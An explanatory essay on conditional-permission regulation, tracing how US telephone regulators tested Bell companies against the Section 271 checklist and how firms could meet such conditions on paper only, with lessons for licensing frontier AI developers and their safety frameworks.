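# Conditional permission for AI developers: verified safeguard checklists and how regulated firms game them

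## What is conditional permission, and why would a regulator use it?

Conditional permission is a rule that lets a firm expand, or put a product on the market, only after it has shown that it meets a list of conditions. In the United States, for example, an aircraft maker cannot sell a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved it, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials and approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a similar way, calls such schemes "approval regulation".

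In 1996 Congress let the regional monopolies that owned most of the country's local telephone lines sell long-distance service to their own customers, but only after they had opened those lines to rivals. The leading AI developers have set similar conditions for themselves, publishing policies that require stronger protection for more dangerous models before release. Some lawmakers want to give those promises legal force. In both industries, the rule is worth having only if someone can check whether a firm has done the required work or just produced the paperwork.

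### The parts of the rule

Any conditional permission has a condition the firm must meet, evidence that the firm has met it, a checker who examines the evidence, a decision-maker who grants or refuses permission, a reward, and a power to withdraw the permission.

American drug law acquired these parts gradually, in response to disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. It tested the liquid for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody tested the product for toxicity until doctors had begun to report deaths. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before sale and let the FDA inspect factories and seize products. The law created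 a condition for sale and a power of recall, but the FDA was still a weak checker because it had only 60 days to refuse a drug and could not run or verify tests of whether the drug worked. Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects.

Conditional permission requires a firm to prove compliance before it proceeds, whereas an ordinary prohibition lets the firm carry on until a regulator proves a violation. Doubt and delay therefore cost the firm money under conditional permission. This is attractive to a regulator who knows much less than the firm does, as is usually the case.

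Conditional permission also gives the firm a reason to produce whatever the checker will accept. Paper compliance means meeting the wording or the measured form of a condition without achieving its purpose. Marius Schwartz, a Georgetown University economist, used the phrase in *Competitive Implications of Bell Operating Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Services*, a sworn statement he wrote for the US Justice Department in May 1997. He argued that the telephone conditions required "full, meaningful implementation" and "not mere paper compliance". One of his examples is a telephone company that must accept orders from its rivals. If it processes those orders by hand, or takes them through a few fax machines that are always busy, it accepts orders but limits how many customers can leave it in a day.

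Paper compliance can happen without lies or bad intentions. In 1986 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, ordered the big local telephone companies to plan a system, called Open Network Architecture, that would make parts of their networks available separately. The FCC expected this system to be "self-enforcing" against discrimination. The companies began retreating from their promises almost at once, and Schwartz thought much of the retreat was inevitable because the promises had been unrealistic. The FCC acknowledged that the companies had not fully built the system but still ruled that they had done enough to earn relief from an older restriction. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1994. Schwartz took the episode as a warning against "paper implementation".

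### Local lines, long distance and the bargain of 1996

Before the 1980s, AT&T's Bell System ran both local and long-distance service across much of the United States. A 1982 court decree that settled a government antitrust case broke up the system and created seven regional Bell companies to run the local networks. The decree also divided the Bell territories into local areas. A Bell company could carry calls within an area, but calls between areas, which the law treats as long distance, went to AT&T, MCI, Sprint and other carriers. According to Jamison's *Competition in Networking*, the aim was to stop the Bell companies from using their local monopolies to hinder competition in other markets.

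A long-distance call begins and ends on local wires, which were the obstacle to competition. The wires from a customer's premises to the telephone company's nearest office, known as the local loop, are by far the most expensive part of a network to duplicate. In 1995 the established local companies, or incumbents, took in $102.8 billion of local revenue, and the newcomers took in $0.6 billion. A newer company that wanted to serve local customers, called a competing carrier, could build its own network, lease pieces of the incumbent's, or buy the incumbent's service at a discount and resell it. All three required the incumbent's help. Even a carrier with its own network had to connect it to the incumbent's, because otherwise its customers couldn't call most of the town. Carriers that leased or resold also needed access to the incumbent's operations support systems, the computer systems for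 ordering, installing, repairing and billing lines. And they needed parity, which means service as quick and as good as the incumbent gave itself.

Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned this dependence into a bargain. A Bell company could sell long-distance service outside its home region straight away. To sell it inside the region, it had to apply state by state and satisfy a 14-point checklist. In plain words, four of the items were these:

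- connect its network to those of competing carriers;
- lease the local loop by itself, without making the carrier take switching or other services too;
- let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed company;
- give competing carriers' customers equal access to emergency calls and directory assistance.

The statute's text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, contains every part of a conditional permission.

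| Part | Section 271 |
|---|---|
| Condition | The 14-point checklist, a separate affiliate for long distance, and a finding that approval serves the public interest |
| Evidence | Binding agreements under which the company is giving competing carriers access, or, if no suitable carrier has asked, a statement of the terms on offer |
| Checker | The state's utility commission, which verifies compliance, and the Justice Department, which evaluates the application |
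| Decision-maker | The FCC, within 90 days, giving "substantial weight" to the Justice Department's view |
| Reward | The right to sell long-distance service from that state |
| Power to take back | The FCC may order a correction, impose a penalty, or suspend or revoke approval |

Congress tried to prevent companies from complying only on paper. Where a competing carrier was already operating, the FCC had to find that the Bell company had "fully implemented" the checklist, and a promise to do so was not enough. A company could rely on a written offer only where no such carrier had asked for access. But Congress also forbade the FCC to limit or extend the checklist's terms, so the regulator could not add an item when it discovered a gap. Congress left open how to establish that a company had implemented an item. In some states that came to involve outside testers, who tried the ordering systems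 before the company applied.

### The same parts in AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. These models are useful for ordinary work, but some may also acquire dangerous capabilities, like helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out AI research with little human involvement. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, monitoring of how people use the model, or protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. They can be copied like any computer file, so a thief could get the model without paying to train it.

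Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises these thresholds as the levels at which stronger security and deployment controls become necessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the promises as "if-then commitments", meaning that if tests show a model has reached a threshold, the developer must respond in a set way. The evidence usually includes an evaluation before safeguards are added, and afterwards either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. During 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had reached a threshold.

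Like Section 271, a safety framework has a condition, evidence and a reward, which is release of the model. But a company that writes its own framework also checks and decides whether it has complied, unless a law or a contract brings in someone else, and nobody outside the company can revoke a permission it gave itself.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers making developers obtain government permission before training a model, before releasing its weights, and before selling access to it over the internet. *Certified Safe* follows aircraft certification more closely. A developer would need authorisation before a large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results. The proposal identifies five main difficulties, including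 how to specify requirements that really amount to readiness and how to design tests that reliably demonstrate them. A scheme that failed at either would produce documents without establishing that a model was ready to deploy.

### Why make the firm wait for its reward?

Critics thought Section 271 was redundant. The same Act already required all incumbents, not just the Bell companies, to connect with competing carriers, lease them parts of the network and sell them service at a discount. Making entry into long distance a reward for meeting an existing legal duty seemed to them only to keep a strong competitor out of that market.

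Schwartz answered by looking at what the duty required of a firm that controls an input its rivals need. Any dominant company resists helping its competitors. Before approval, a Bell operating company (BOC) could enter the long-distance business sooner by cooperating, but after approval it had what it wanted and "time is on the BOC's side."

Being allowed to sell long-distance service also gave a Bell company a less obvious reason to hamper its rivals. Many customers like to buy local and long-distance service from one company, on one bill, and some will pay extra for it. Once a Bell company could sell that package, every carrier that obtained good local lines competed with it for those customers. Price regulation added to the incentive, because regulators held down the company's local prices but largely left its long-distance prices alone. A natural way to profit from the local monopoly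 was therefore to hamper rivals and charge more for long-distance service.

None of this would matter if a regulator could simply compel cooperation. To do that, according to Schwartz, the regulator has to detect the abuse, which means knowing what the company did and often what else it could have done. It has to prove the abuse, perhaps to a court that knows less about the industry than the regulator does, against a company that can offer an innocent explanation for every slow repair. It also has to make the expected penalty larger than the expected gain, which requires very large fines if detection and proof are both unlikely. The Bell companies argued that any discrimination serious enough to affect customers would be noticeable. Schwartz replied that noticing a difference in service does not prove its cause.

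These difficulties are worst when the arrangement is new. Anyone can see the decline if a company that has connected rivals within five days for ten years now takes fifteen, but if no company has ever leased a local loop to a rival, nobody outside the firm knows how long the work should take. Schwartz's best example was Minnesota, where the state's utility commission decided in October 1985 that customers should be able to use rival carriers for toll calls within their local area without dialling extra digits. U S West, the Bell company there, asked the commission to reconsider, lost, asked again in 1992, lost again and went to court. The change arrived in February 1996, more than ten years after the decision, though the technology had long been available. By contrast, the Bell companies did set up equal access for all long-distance carriers on calls between areas after the break-up. Schwartz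 called this a considerable achievement and credited it largely to the fact that the Bell companies could not sell such calls themselves.

Schwartz therefore wanted the FCC to let a Bell company offer long-distance service only after it had "irreversibly opened" its local market. The best sign of that would be competing carriers using the new arrangements on a commercial scale. If few carriers had appeared, the company should have to show that its systems worked under real business conditions and could grow quickly. Waiting would also create a record of working service. Regulators could later hold the company to that record and so detect backsliding, a decline in compliance after approval. They would need the record because Schwartz did not expect much from revocation. Taking long-distance service away from a company that already had customers would be difficult and disruptive, and a freeze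 on signing up new customers would be more practical but a weaker threat.

He accepted that delay had drawbacks. It would postpone a Bell company's possible savings of 2 to 2.5 cents a minute on billing and marketing, at a time when the average long-distance call cost about 13.5 cents a minute, and customers would wait longer for a single bill. But he thought local competition would bring larger gains, because the local market was about twice the size and still mostly a monopoly.

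By September 1999 no Bell company had won approval to offer long-distance service in any state, and five applications had failed. Critics concluded that the standard was too strict. Schwartz (1999), in *Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance*, replied that the companies would hold out as long as they thought regulators might relax the standard, so campaigns to soften it could cause the failures critics complained about. He added that the companies' reluctance should fade as rivals took their large business customers anyway, leaving them less to protect. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any length of delay.

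A comparison with GTE is more informative, because GTE had no reward to wait for. It was the largest local telephone company outside the Bell group and had the same duties towards competing carriers, but from 1996 it could sell long distance without meeting the checklist. *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* (Mini, 2001) compares how GTE and the Bell companies negotiated with the same entrant, AT&T, in the 22 sampled states where both operated. Reaching an approved agreement took an estimated 462 days with a Bell company and 853 with GTE. GTE went to federal court earlier than the Act allowed in 16 of those states, and the Bell companies did so in three. GTE also offered AT&T a smaller discount than the Bell companies did on residential lines for resale in 15 of 18 comparisons.

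AT&T helped fund the study and supplied data on its negotiations, and Schwartz supervised the dissertation behind it. The Bell territories were also denser and had more business customers, so AT&T may have pushed harder there. Mini could not rule this out, but he pointed out that AT&T had approached both companies within days of each other in most states, and that a more profitable territory should have given a Bell company more reason to resist. The gap in litigation is also hard to explain by geography. On balance, the study is good evidence that the prospect of a reward changed how the Bell companies negotiated. Mini did not claim that the public was better off, and a signed agreement does not show that the lines and ordering systems then worked.

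### When does faking pay?

A small calculation shows what the checker has to achieve. Suppose that permission is worth V to a firm. Real compliance costs C, and paper compliance costs a smaller amount, c. The checker catches a fake before approval with probability q, where catching means being able to prove it, and the firm then loses the permission and pays a penalty L. If the checker misses the fake, someone exposes it later with probability r, and the firm loses R. A firm that cares only about money will comply for real when

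q(V + L) + (1 − q)rR > C − c

The left side is what the firm expects to lose by faking, and the right side is what it saves.

Suppose V = 100, C = 30, c = 5, L = 10, R = 20 and r = 0.5. These numbers are invented to show the pattern. Faking saves 25. If the checker catches one fake in ten, the firm expects to lose 0.1 × 110 = 11 before approval and 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 afterwards. The total of 20 is less than the saving, so the firm fakes. If the checker catches one in five, the expected loss is 22 + 8 = 30, so the firm complies. The break-even catch rate is 15%, which is not a demanding standard, because the firm would be risking 100 to save 25.

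This assumes that a firm caught faking loses the permission for good. Telephone regulation did not work like that. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications* notes that companies filed some applications again after a denial or a withdrawal. So let a firm that the checker catches pay the penalty, do the real work after all, and refile, with the delay costing it D. It now loses D, L and the cost C that it had hoped to avoid, but it still gets the prize. The condition becomes

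q(D + L + C) + (1 − q)rR > C − c

With D = 15 and a catch rate of one in five, the expected loss is 0.2 × 55 = 11 before approval and 8 afterwards. The total of 19 is less than 25, so faking is again the better option.

| Rule | Catch rate (q) | Expected loss from faking | Saving from faking | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second chance | 0.1 | 20 | 25 | Faking |
| No second chance | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | Real compliance |
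| Refiling allowed, D = 15 | 0.2 | 19 | 25 | Faking |

The permission's value, V, is no longer in the formula, because a firm that cheats still gets the permission in the end. However valuable the permission is, it now deters faking only through D, the cost of getting it late. To restore real compliance here, the regulator would have to catch more than a third of fakes, raise the penalty from 10 to above 40, or raise the cost of delay above 45. If Schwartz's doubts about revocation are right and little can be done to the firm after approval, R is close to zero, and the checker must catch more than 45% of fakes when refiling is allowed.

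A regulator could forbid refiling, but that would be harsh on honest firms, which sometimes fail tests too. Suppose firms get no second chance and the checker wrongly rejects real compliance with probability e. The first term of the original condition then shrinks from q(V + L) to (q − e)(V + L). At a catch rate of one in five and a false-rejection rate of one in ten, the expected loss from faking, measured against the honest firm's own risk, is 11 + 8 = 19, and faking is profitable again. A strict checker therefore does little good unless it rejects fakers much more often than honest firms.

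The model leaves out the fact that firms can comply partially, rarely know q, and can lower q by spending more on a better fake. It also leaves out the harm that a successful fake does to others.

### Two limits of the telephone comparison

Congress wrote Section 271 to protect competition, whereas AI safety frameworks aim to prevent severe harm, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to build. When a Bell company complied only on paper, competing carriers lost orders and customers paid too much. Regulators could mostly correct this, and the carriers had every reason to complain, so they were a steady source of evidence. Schwartz's best test of an open market, the arrival of real competitors, relies on this evidence. A weak safeguard on an AI model may have no such regular victims to report it. Months without a catastrophe are also poor evidence that the safeguard works, since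 the harm is rare. If the harm does happen, much of the loss falls on people outside the company, so the R that a developer has to fear may be far smaller than the damage.

Schwartz's argument also applies only partly to AI developers. A developer that has released its model has less reason to keep spending on safeguards, just as a Bell company had less reason to help its rivals once it had entered long distance. Outsiders also know less than the developer about what its safeguards can do. But the Bell companies were tempted to withhold local lines from competitors because they supplied their own rivals, and a safety framework does not regulate that kind of relationship.

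The other limit is that recent attempts to draw lessons for AI from the 1996 Act have mostly concerned market power. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), published for the Act's thirtieth anniversary, treats chips, cloud computing and models as the new chokepoints and recommends fair, non-discriminatory access to them as the first step. Safety evaluation and auditing come second, because, it argues, nobody can audit a system that they cannot see or test. The paper describes the bargain with the incumbents in one sentence, as a promise of entry into new markets in exchange for opening the old ones. It does not discuss how regulators were to know that a company had opened its old market.

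## How did US telephone regulators test whether companies met the checklist?

Regulators learned mostly by rejecting applications how to tell whether a Bell company had opened its local market. The FCC rejected five in 1997 and 1998 and approved its first, Bell Atlantic's for New York, in December 1999. By then the state had spent about two and a half years reviewing the company, and the consulting firm KPMG had tested Bell Atlantic's systems by acting as a competing carrier.

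### From the state commission to the FCC

Bell Atlantic gave New York's utility commission a draft application in February 1997. That July a judge at the commission concluded that the company had made an initial case for some of its offerings but had not proved that they were commercially available, that its procedures were standard, that it delivered on time, or that its figures could establish parity. In the technical meetings that followed, the company and its rivals worked out details such as the rules for filling in an order. In April 1998 Bell Atlantic committed to an outside test of its operations support systems and to a performance assurance plan, a schedule of automatic payments it would owe if its service to competing carriers fell below set standards.

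The federal stage was much quicker because Congress allowed only 90 days for it. The FCC's decision, *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999), gives the dates. Bell Atlantic filed on 29 September 1999. On 18 October the New York commission reported that the company met the whole checklist, and 57 parties sent comments, more than 20 of them in favour. The Justice Department sent its evaluation on 1 November, and the parties replied to one another on 8 November. The FCC decided on 21 December, the 83rd day.

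The company bore the burden of proof throughout, even on checklist items that nobody disputed. It had to prove each item by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning its evidence had to be more convincing than the evidence against it. The company first had to present facts that would establish compliance if true. Its rivals then had to produce their own evidence or risk losing the point. The FCC gave sworn statements more weight than unsupported claims, and isolated incidents were usually not enough to prove a general failure.

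The FCC had 90 days to decide each application, which was too short to settle every factual dispute, so it treated the state commission and the Justice Department rather like expert witnesses. If a state had investigated thoroughly, the FCC was prepared to find its evidence more persuasive than the Justice Department's. Most of the checking therefore had to happen in the state before the 90 days began.

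The standard depended on whether the Bell company did the same job for itself as for its rivals. If it did, the standard was parity, meaning it had to serve rivals in "substantially the same time and manner". If it did the job only for rivals, such as moving a customer's line to another carrier's equipment, the service had to give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete". The FCC refused to set a numerical threshold for either standard and said it would look at all the circumstances of each case. This made it harder for a company to pass by making a single figure look good, but it also meant that nobody could know in advance exactly what would pass.

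### What the refusals taught

Circuit Judge Tatel (2000), in *AT&T Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, summarised the reasons for the five refusals.

| Application | Refused | What the company had failed to show |
|---|---|---|
| SBC, Oklahoma | 1997 | A qualifying agreement with a carrier competing for homes and businesses |
| Ameritech, Michigan | 1997 | Equal access to operations support systems, to network connections and to emergency calls |
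| BellSouth, South Carolina | 1997 | Equal access to operations support systems; leased network parts that carriers could combine; discounts on certain services for resale |
| BellSouth, Louisiana | 1998 | Equal access to operations support systems; services available for resale |
| BellSouth, Louisiana (second attempt) | 1998 | Equal access to operations support systems and to leased network parts |

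Four of the five applications failed on operations support systems. A carrier needs to know quickly whether the Bell company has accepted its order, because a customer is waiting for a service date. In Michigan, between 14% and 45% of confirmations took more than three days, and in South Carolina, between 38% and 90% took more than 24 hours. BellSouth also sent some notices by fax, so carriers had to retype them into their own computers. This was close to Schwartz's example of paper compliance, which also involved busy fax machines.

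The companies said the rejections and delays happened because carriers filled in their orders badly. The FCC did not accept this, because it could not tell how many of the errors were the carriers' fault. A carrier that has never received clear instructions will also make mistakes. A later applicant therefore needed evidence that could separate its own failures from the carriers' errors.

The FCC also used the Michigan refusal to set out what an application had to contain. A promise to fix a problem did not count as evidence of present compliance. The company had to include all its evidence when it filed. It could add facts later only to answer its opponents, and those facts could not date from after the comment deadline on day 20. If a company broke this rule, the FCC could ignore the new material or restart the 90-day review. Without these limits, a company could file early and use its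 rivals' objections to repair its case during the review, leaving them to argue against what the FCC called a "moving target".

By the time of the New York case, the FCC had settled on the best evidence, which was actual commercial use, meaning the record of carriers placing real orders for lines. Without that, it would consider tests between the Bell company and a carrier, tests by an independent third party, and the company's own internal tests. It listed these in that order but did not say it was ranking them. It said the weight of a third-party test would depend on the tester's qualifications, experience and independence, and on the test's scope and conditions.

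Commercial use is good evidence only where there is enough of it. When BellSouth applied for the second time in Louisiana, it had leased only 107 local loops to rivals in the whole state. Carriers avoid systems that work badly, so the regulator gets the least commercial evidence about those systems. A mock competitor can fill that gap because it keeps placing orders however bad the service is.

### A mock competitor in New York

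The New York commission hired KPMG and supervised its work. Bell Atlantic had agreed to pay for the test, according to the Department of Justice (1999), but neither KPMG nor its partner Hewlett-Packard reported to the company. KPMG wrote a detailed test plan, then acted as the operations department of a new telephone company, looking up customer records, placing and tracking orders, reporting faults and checking bills. Hewlett-Packard acted as the new company's computer department and built the link to Bell Atlantic's systems. The orders were for test accounts in telephone exchanges across the state.

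A rival carrier's order entered Bell Atlantic's systems through a gateway, which checked it and sent it back with a rejection notice if something was missing. A valid order then either went automatically into the system that handled Bell Atlantic's own retail orders or went to a clerk, who typed it in. The carrier received a confirmation with a date for the work, and later separate notices when the work and the billing were finished. The carrier could lose time or a customer at any of these steps.

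Over fifteen months KPMG evaluated 855 items. Some were transactions, and others were inspections of how Bell Atlantic ran its procedures and whether its manuals were correct and useful. KPMG sent in orders with deliberate errors, cancelled some orders and changed others halfway through. It also ran stress tests, in one case at 150% of the highest hourly volume that Bell Atlantic had reported. Because KPMG knew exactly what each order contained, it could tell when one was wrongly rejected. Earlier disputes over who had caused an error had lacked that kind of evidence.

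In a blind test, the company cannot tell which orders come from the tester and so cannot give them special care. New York's test was not fully blind, because the orders arrived on dedicated circuits and Bell Atlantic knew who owned each one. As a precaution, KPMG accepted only documents that were available to every carrier. Commission staff monitored the testers' telephone calls with Bell Atlantic, and competing carriers could join conference calls. KPMG also observed the service that real carriers were getting at the same time. This was probably the most valuable precaution, since special treatment should show up as a gap between the mock carrier's service and everyone else's.

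When KPMG found a fault, it could log an exception, a formal record of something that did not meet expectations. Bell Atlantic would generally fix the problem, and KPMG would retest until it was satisfied. KPMG called this a military-style approach, or "test until you pass". One exception was that carriers could not report a fault on a customer's new line right after it was connected. Bell Atlantic added the missing function in April 1999, and KPMG verified that it would solve the problem.

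Retesting made the test a way to fix the companies' systems as well as examine them. The Department of Justice thought the test had done a good deal to open the market, and KPMG believed it had left carriers with working components that a single diagnostic check would not have produced. This is a strong argument for retesting when a regulator's aim is a working system.

Retesting does change what a pass means, however. A pass on the fourth attempt is evidence that one fault is gone, but little evidence about faults that nobody tested for. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a system that is not good enough still passes a particular check one time in ten. If the company can take the check five times without improving anything, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is mainly a danger for checks of speed or error rates, which vary from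 week to week. It hardly applies to a missing function like the one for reporting faults, because a function is either there or not.

A repair can also pass its retest and then fail in use. KPMG found that when customers moved to a rival, their directory listings sometimes disappeared. Bell Atlantic introduced a new process that relied heavily on manual checks, and KPMG reviewed it. The Department of Justice cited later evidence that perhaps more than 10% of these moves still led to dropped or delayed listings. The FCC was less concerned because it thought Bell Atlantic was catching and restoring the lost listings promptly, and it noted that few carriers had complained.

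Bell Atlantic did not pass every item. KPMG compared how long the company took to complete certain orders for rivals and for its own customers. After allowing for differences in the orders, KPMG found an unexplained gap of 0.56 days and marked its analysis "Not Satisfied". The state commission and the FCC both concluded that a gap of about half a day did not amount to discrimination.

The largest difference between the test and real business was in flow-through, the share of orders the system processes without a clerk. In KPMG's test, flow-through was over 99% for complete leased lines (the loop together with switching and transport) and over 85% for loops alone. In live use, across all leased parts of the network, it was 59% in August 1999 and 63% in September.

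The FCC attributed the difference mostly to the carriers. They all used the same system, yet in September their individual rates for complete leased lines ranged from about 1% to 83%. The state commission had traced over 30% of the failures to carriers' errors, mostly typing mistakes. This is reasonable evidence that the software worked. But if errors explained about a third of the failures, most had some other cause, and Bell Atlantic itself estimated that flow-through would have reached only 75% if it had rejected faulty orders instead of correcting them by hand. KPMG's 99% counted only orders that the system was designed to process automatically, and did not measure what share of a real carrier's orders would be of that kind.

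### The Justice Department's doubts

The Department of Justice judged these applications by its own standard, which was whether the local market was "fully and irreversibly open" to competition. Schwartz had used a similar phrase in 1997, and by the time of the New York application he was a senior economist in the department's antitrust division and one of those who signed its evaluation. The department looked at all three ways of entering the market (building a network, leasing parts of the Bell company's, and reselling its service) and wanted each to be open for both homes and businesses. The best proof was broad competition already under way. Without it, the department asked whether the necessary arrangements had been shown to work and whether there were benchmarks to prevent backsliding.

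Competing carriers served 8.9% of New York's ordinary lines in June 1999, compared with less than 5% nationally. The department had no substantial concerns about carriers that built their own networks or resold Bell Atlantic's service. Leasing was the weak point, accounting for only about 13% of the competitors' lines.

Most orders for a leased loop required a "hot cut", in which a technician disconnected a working line from Bell Atlantic's equipment and reconnected it to a rival's. If the cut went well, the customer lost service for no more than five minutes. The Department of Justice found that about 30% of Bell Atlantic's confirmations and rejections of these orders were late. The company had acknowledged that as many as 30 to 40% of its confirmations were inaccurate. Even on the most favourable figures, it missed the scheduled time for around 10% of the cuts.

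The department blamed much of this on manual work. In August, more than 83% of loop orders needed some handling by staff, as did almost half the orders for complete leased lines. Confirming a leased-line order took an average of 13 minutes automatically and 15 hours manually. The department did not think that this was causing serious trouble for customers yet, but it expected orders to grow quickly and doubted that clerks could keep up. KPMG's test did not show whether they could, because it had concentrated on the computer systems and had not comprehensively assessed manual handling.

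The test had also left out loops for digital subscriber line (DSL) service, which carries high-speed internet over copper telephone wires. Bell Atlantic confirmed only 55% of orders for the main type of DSL loop on time in September.

Bell Atlantic argued that the problems with loops affected only a small share of the lines that rivals had ordered. The department replied that the share was small because the service had been so poor, and that several carriers had limited or postponed their plans as a result. This is a good answer, and it applies to commercial evidence generally, because a regulator that counts only the orders carriers placed will miss the customers they never tried to serve.

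The department believed that the remaining problems could be solved soon. Bell Atlantic had begun or promised repairs to most of them, but it had applied before anyone could see the results. The department wrote that an applicant should "cross the finish line, not merely come within sight of it". It told the FCC that the commission could properly refuse the application, or perhaps approve it on condition that Bell Atlantic prove the repairs had worked before selling long distance. It did not rule out approval if better evidence arrived.

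### Why the FCC approved anyway

The FCC judged manual handling by how it had held up as orders grew. Monthly orders for leased parts of the network rose from 8,612 in January 1999 to 69,791 in September. The share of confirmations and rejections sent on time also rose, from 88% in June to 94% in August and September. These figures are better evidence about real volumes than anything in KPMG's report, because they reflect the work of the clerks who handled orders by hand. But they cover only the volumes reached by September, and the department was worried about further growth.

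The FCC said it was confident partly because Bell Atlantic had committed to helping carriers improve their orders. It added that the commitment was not decisive, and it distinguished between improving a system that already complied and promising to repair one that did not. Even so, giving the commitment any weight fits poorly with the FCC's rule that promises are not evidence of compliance.

The dispute over hot cuts shows how much depended on someone checking the company's own figures. Bell Atlantic had already withdrawn all its hot-cut data from before 18 June 1999 after rivals challenged them. It then reported that it had completed 94% of cuts on time in July. AT&T, which was entering the local market as a competitor, said the figure for its own orders was 76%. Staff at the New York commission checked every AT&T order for July and August and found that AT&T's on-time rate for July was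 88%. After correcting for those orders, they put the rate for all carriers at about 91% in both months.

The Department of Justice pointed out that this was right only if Bell Atlantic had reported every other carrier's orders correctly, which nobody had checked. It also objected that a rescheduled hot cut could count as on time even when Bell Atlantic had caused the delay. The FCC answered that no other carrier had submitted its own data, and that KPMG had traced only about 11% of postponements to Bell Atlantic. The state's target for on-time cuts was 95%, but the FCC accepted 90%. In its published summary, the FCC based its finding on that figure and two others: no more than 5% of hot cuts had interrupted a customer's service, and carriers had reported installation trouble on fewer than 2% of the lines.

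The FCC did not require Bell Atlantic to pass a separate test for DSL loops. It judged all loops together because Bell Atlantic had supplied only 653 DSL loops in September, compared with about 50,000 leased voice loops up to that month, and the state had barely begun to write standards for DSL. This was understandable for a new product, but an average made up almost entirely of voice lines is very weak evidence about DSL. The FCC seems to have recognised the problem, because it told future applicants what DSL evidence it would expect.

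The Department of Justice and the FCC largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether Bell Atlantic had to make the last improvements before approval or could make them afterward. The Department thought the prospect of offering long-distance service was a stronger incentive than any later penalty, for much the same reasons Schwartz had given two years earlier. The FCC was confident that the performance assurance plan, together with its own power to suspend the permission, would keep Bell Atlantic's service from getting worse. KPMG's final report, of August 1999, could not settle the disagreement because it described systems run by a company that still needed to pass, and no test at that stage could have shown how the company would behave after approval. Within months of the approval, carriers were complaining that their orders had gone missing.

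### The appeal

AT&T and Covad, a DSL provider, appealed a week after the decision. The court refused to suspend the approval while it considered the case, and Bell Atlantic began selling long distance in New York in January 2000. On 1 August the court upheld the FCC on every point.

The judges asked only whether the FCC had considered the relevant factors and given rational reasons, the usual test for an agency's decision, and not whether Bell Atlantic had really opened its market. Tatel saw further reason to defer to the FCC because the subject was technical and changing fast, and because much of the FCC's decision reviewed work by an expert state commission. The court thus relied on the FCC, which had relied heavily on the state commission, the only one of the three that had looked at individual orders.

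The challengers argued that a company that served rivals badly on DSL loops could not have "fully implemented" the checklist. Tatel replied that the law required equal access to local loops but did not say whether the company had to prove it separately for each kind. He found it reasonable for the FCC not to require separate proof for DSL while the service was new and made up a small fraction of orders, but he expected such proof once it had grown.

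On hot cuts, he held that choosing between 90% and 95% was the FCC's job. The law required the FCC to give the Justice Department's evaluation substantial weight, but not to adopt the same threshold.

Bell Atlantic formally bore the burden of proving compliance, but once it had made a plausible case, the remaining doubt could count against its rivals. AT&T had reported many service interruptions after hot cuts. State staff reviewed 167 of them and found that Bell Atlantic had caused 66 and had not caused 75. They could not determine the cause of the other 26. The FCC counted only the 66, which kept the interruption rate below 5%. AT&T argued that the 26 unexplained cases should also count against Bell Atlantic, since it had to prove compliance. This would have raised the rate to 6.5%. Tatel disagreed, because Bell Atlantic had presented its evidence and the unexplained cases were a weakness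 in AT&T's attempt to rebut it.

Tatel also accepted the FCC's argument that a standard could be too strict. If approval seemed out of reach, Bell companies would have less reason to cooperate with state regulators, and customers would wait longer for cheaper long-distance calls. He thought the FCC had demanded real evidence without letting "the infeasible perfect" push out "the feasible good". By then, the FCC had approved a second application, from SBC in Texas.

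## How were performance figures scored, and how could a pass mislead?

In New York, Bell Atlantic and AT&T disagreed about how many hot cuts Bell Atlantic had finished on time in July 1999. They were arguing about a metric, a rule for turning a month of orders or repairs into a single number. Typical metrics were the percentage of installation dates that an incumbent missed and the average time it took to restore a dead line. Each metric had to define which orders counted, when the clock started and stopped, and who was to blame for a delay.

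By 2003 more than 40 states had performance assurance plans, which typically used statistical tests to decide when performance on a metric required a payment. Sappington, Wood and colleagues (2003), in *Regulatory Performance Measurement Plans and the Development of Competitive Local Exchange Telecommunications*, examined the Texas plan, a model for several other states, using data from September 2001 to August 2002. The Brattle Group, a consultancy where two of the four economists worked, published the paper. The paper names no sponsor, but SBC, the Bell company in Texas, supplied the data and helped design its example of the reform it recommends, under which SBC stood to pay less.

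### How one measure became 5,280

Under the parity standard, the Texas plan compared SBC's results for rivals with SBC's results for its own customers. For other measures, the plan set a benchmark, a fixed level chosen in advance. For instance, SBC had to install 95% of small orders for one type of digital loop within four business days. About 36% of the measures with a standard used parity, and the rest used a benchmark.

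A parity test does not protect against service that is equally bad for everyone. In Michigan, a competing carrier, TDS Metrocom, complained that SBC's database was often wrong about which loops could carry DSL. The FCC answered in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) on that state that such errors would not amount to discrimination, because SBC's own DSL affiliate used the same data. A benchmark avoids this problem, but setting one requires knowing what level of service a competitor needs.

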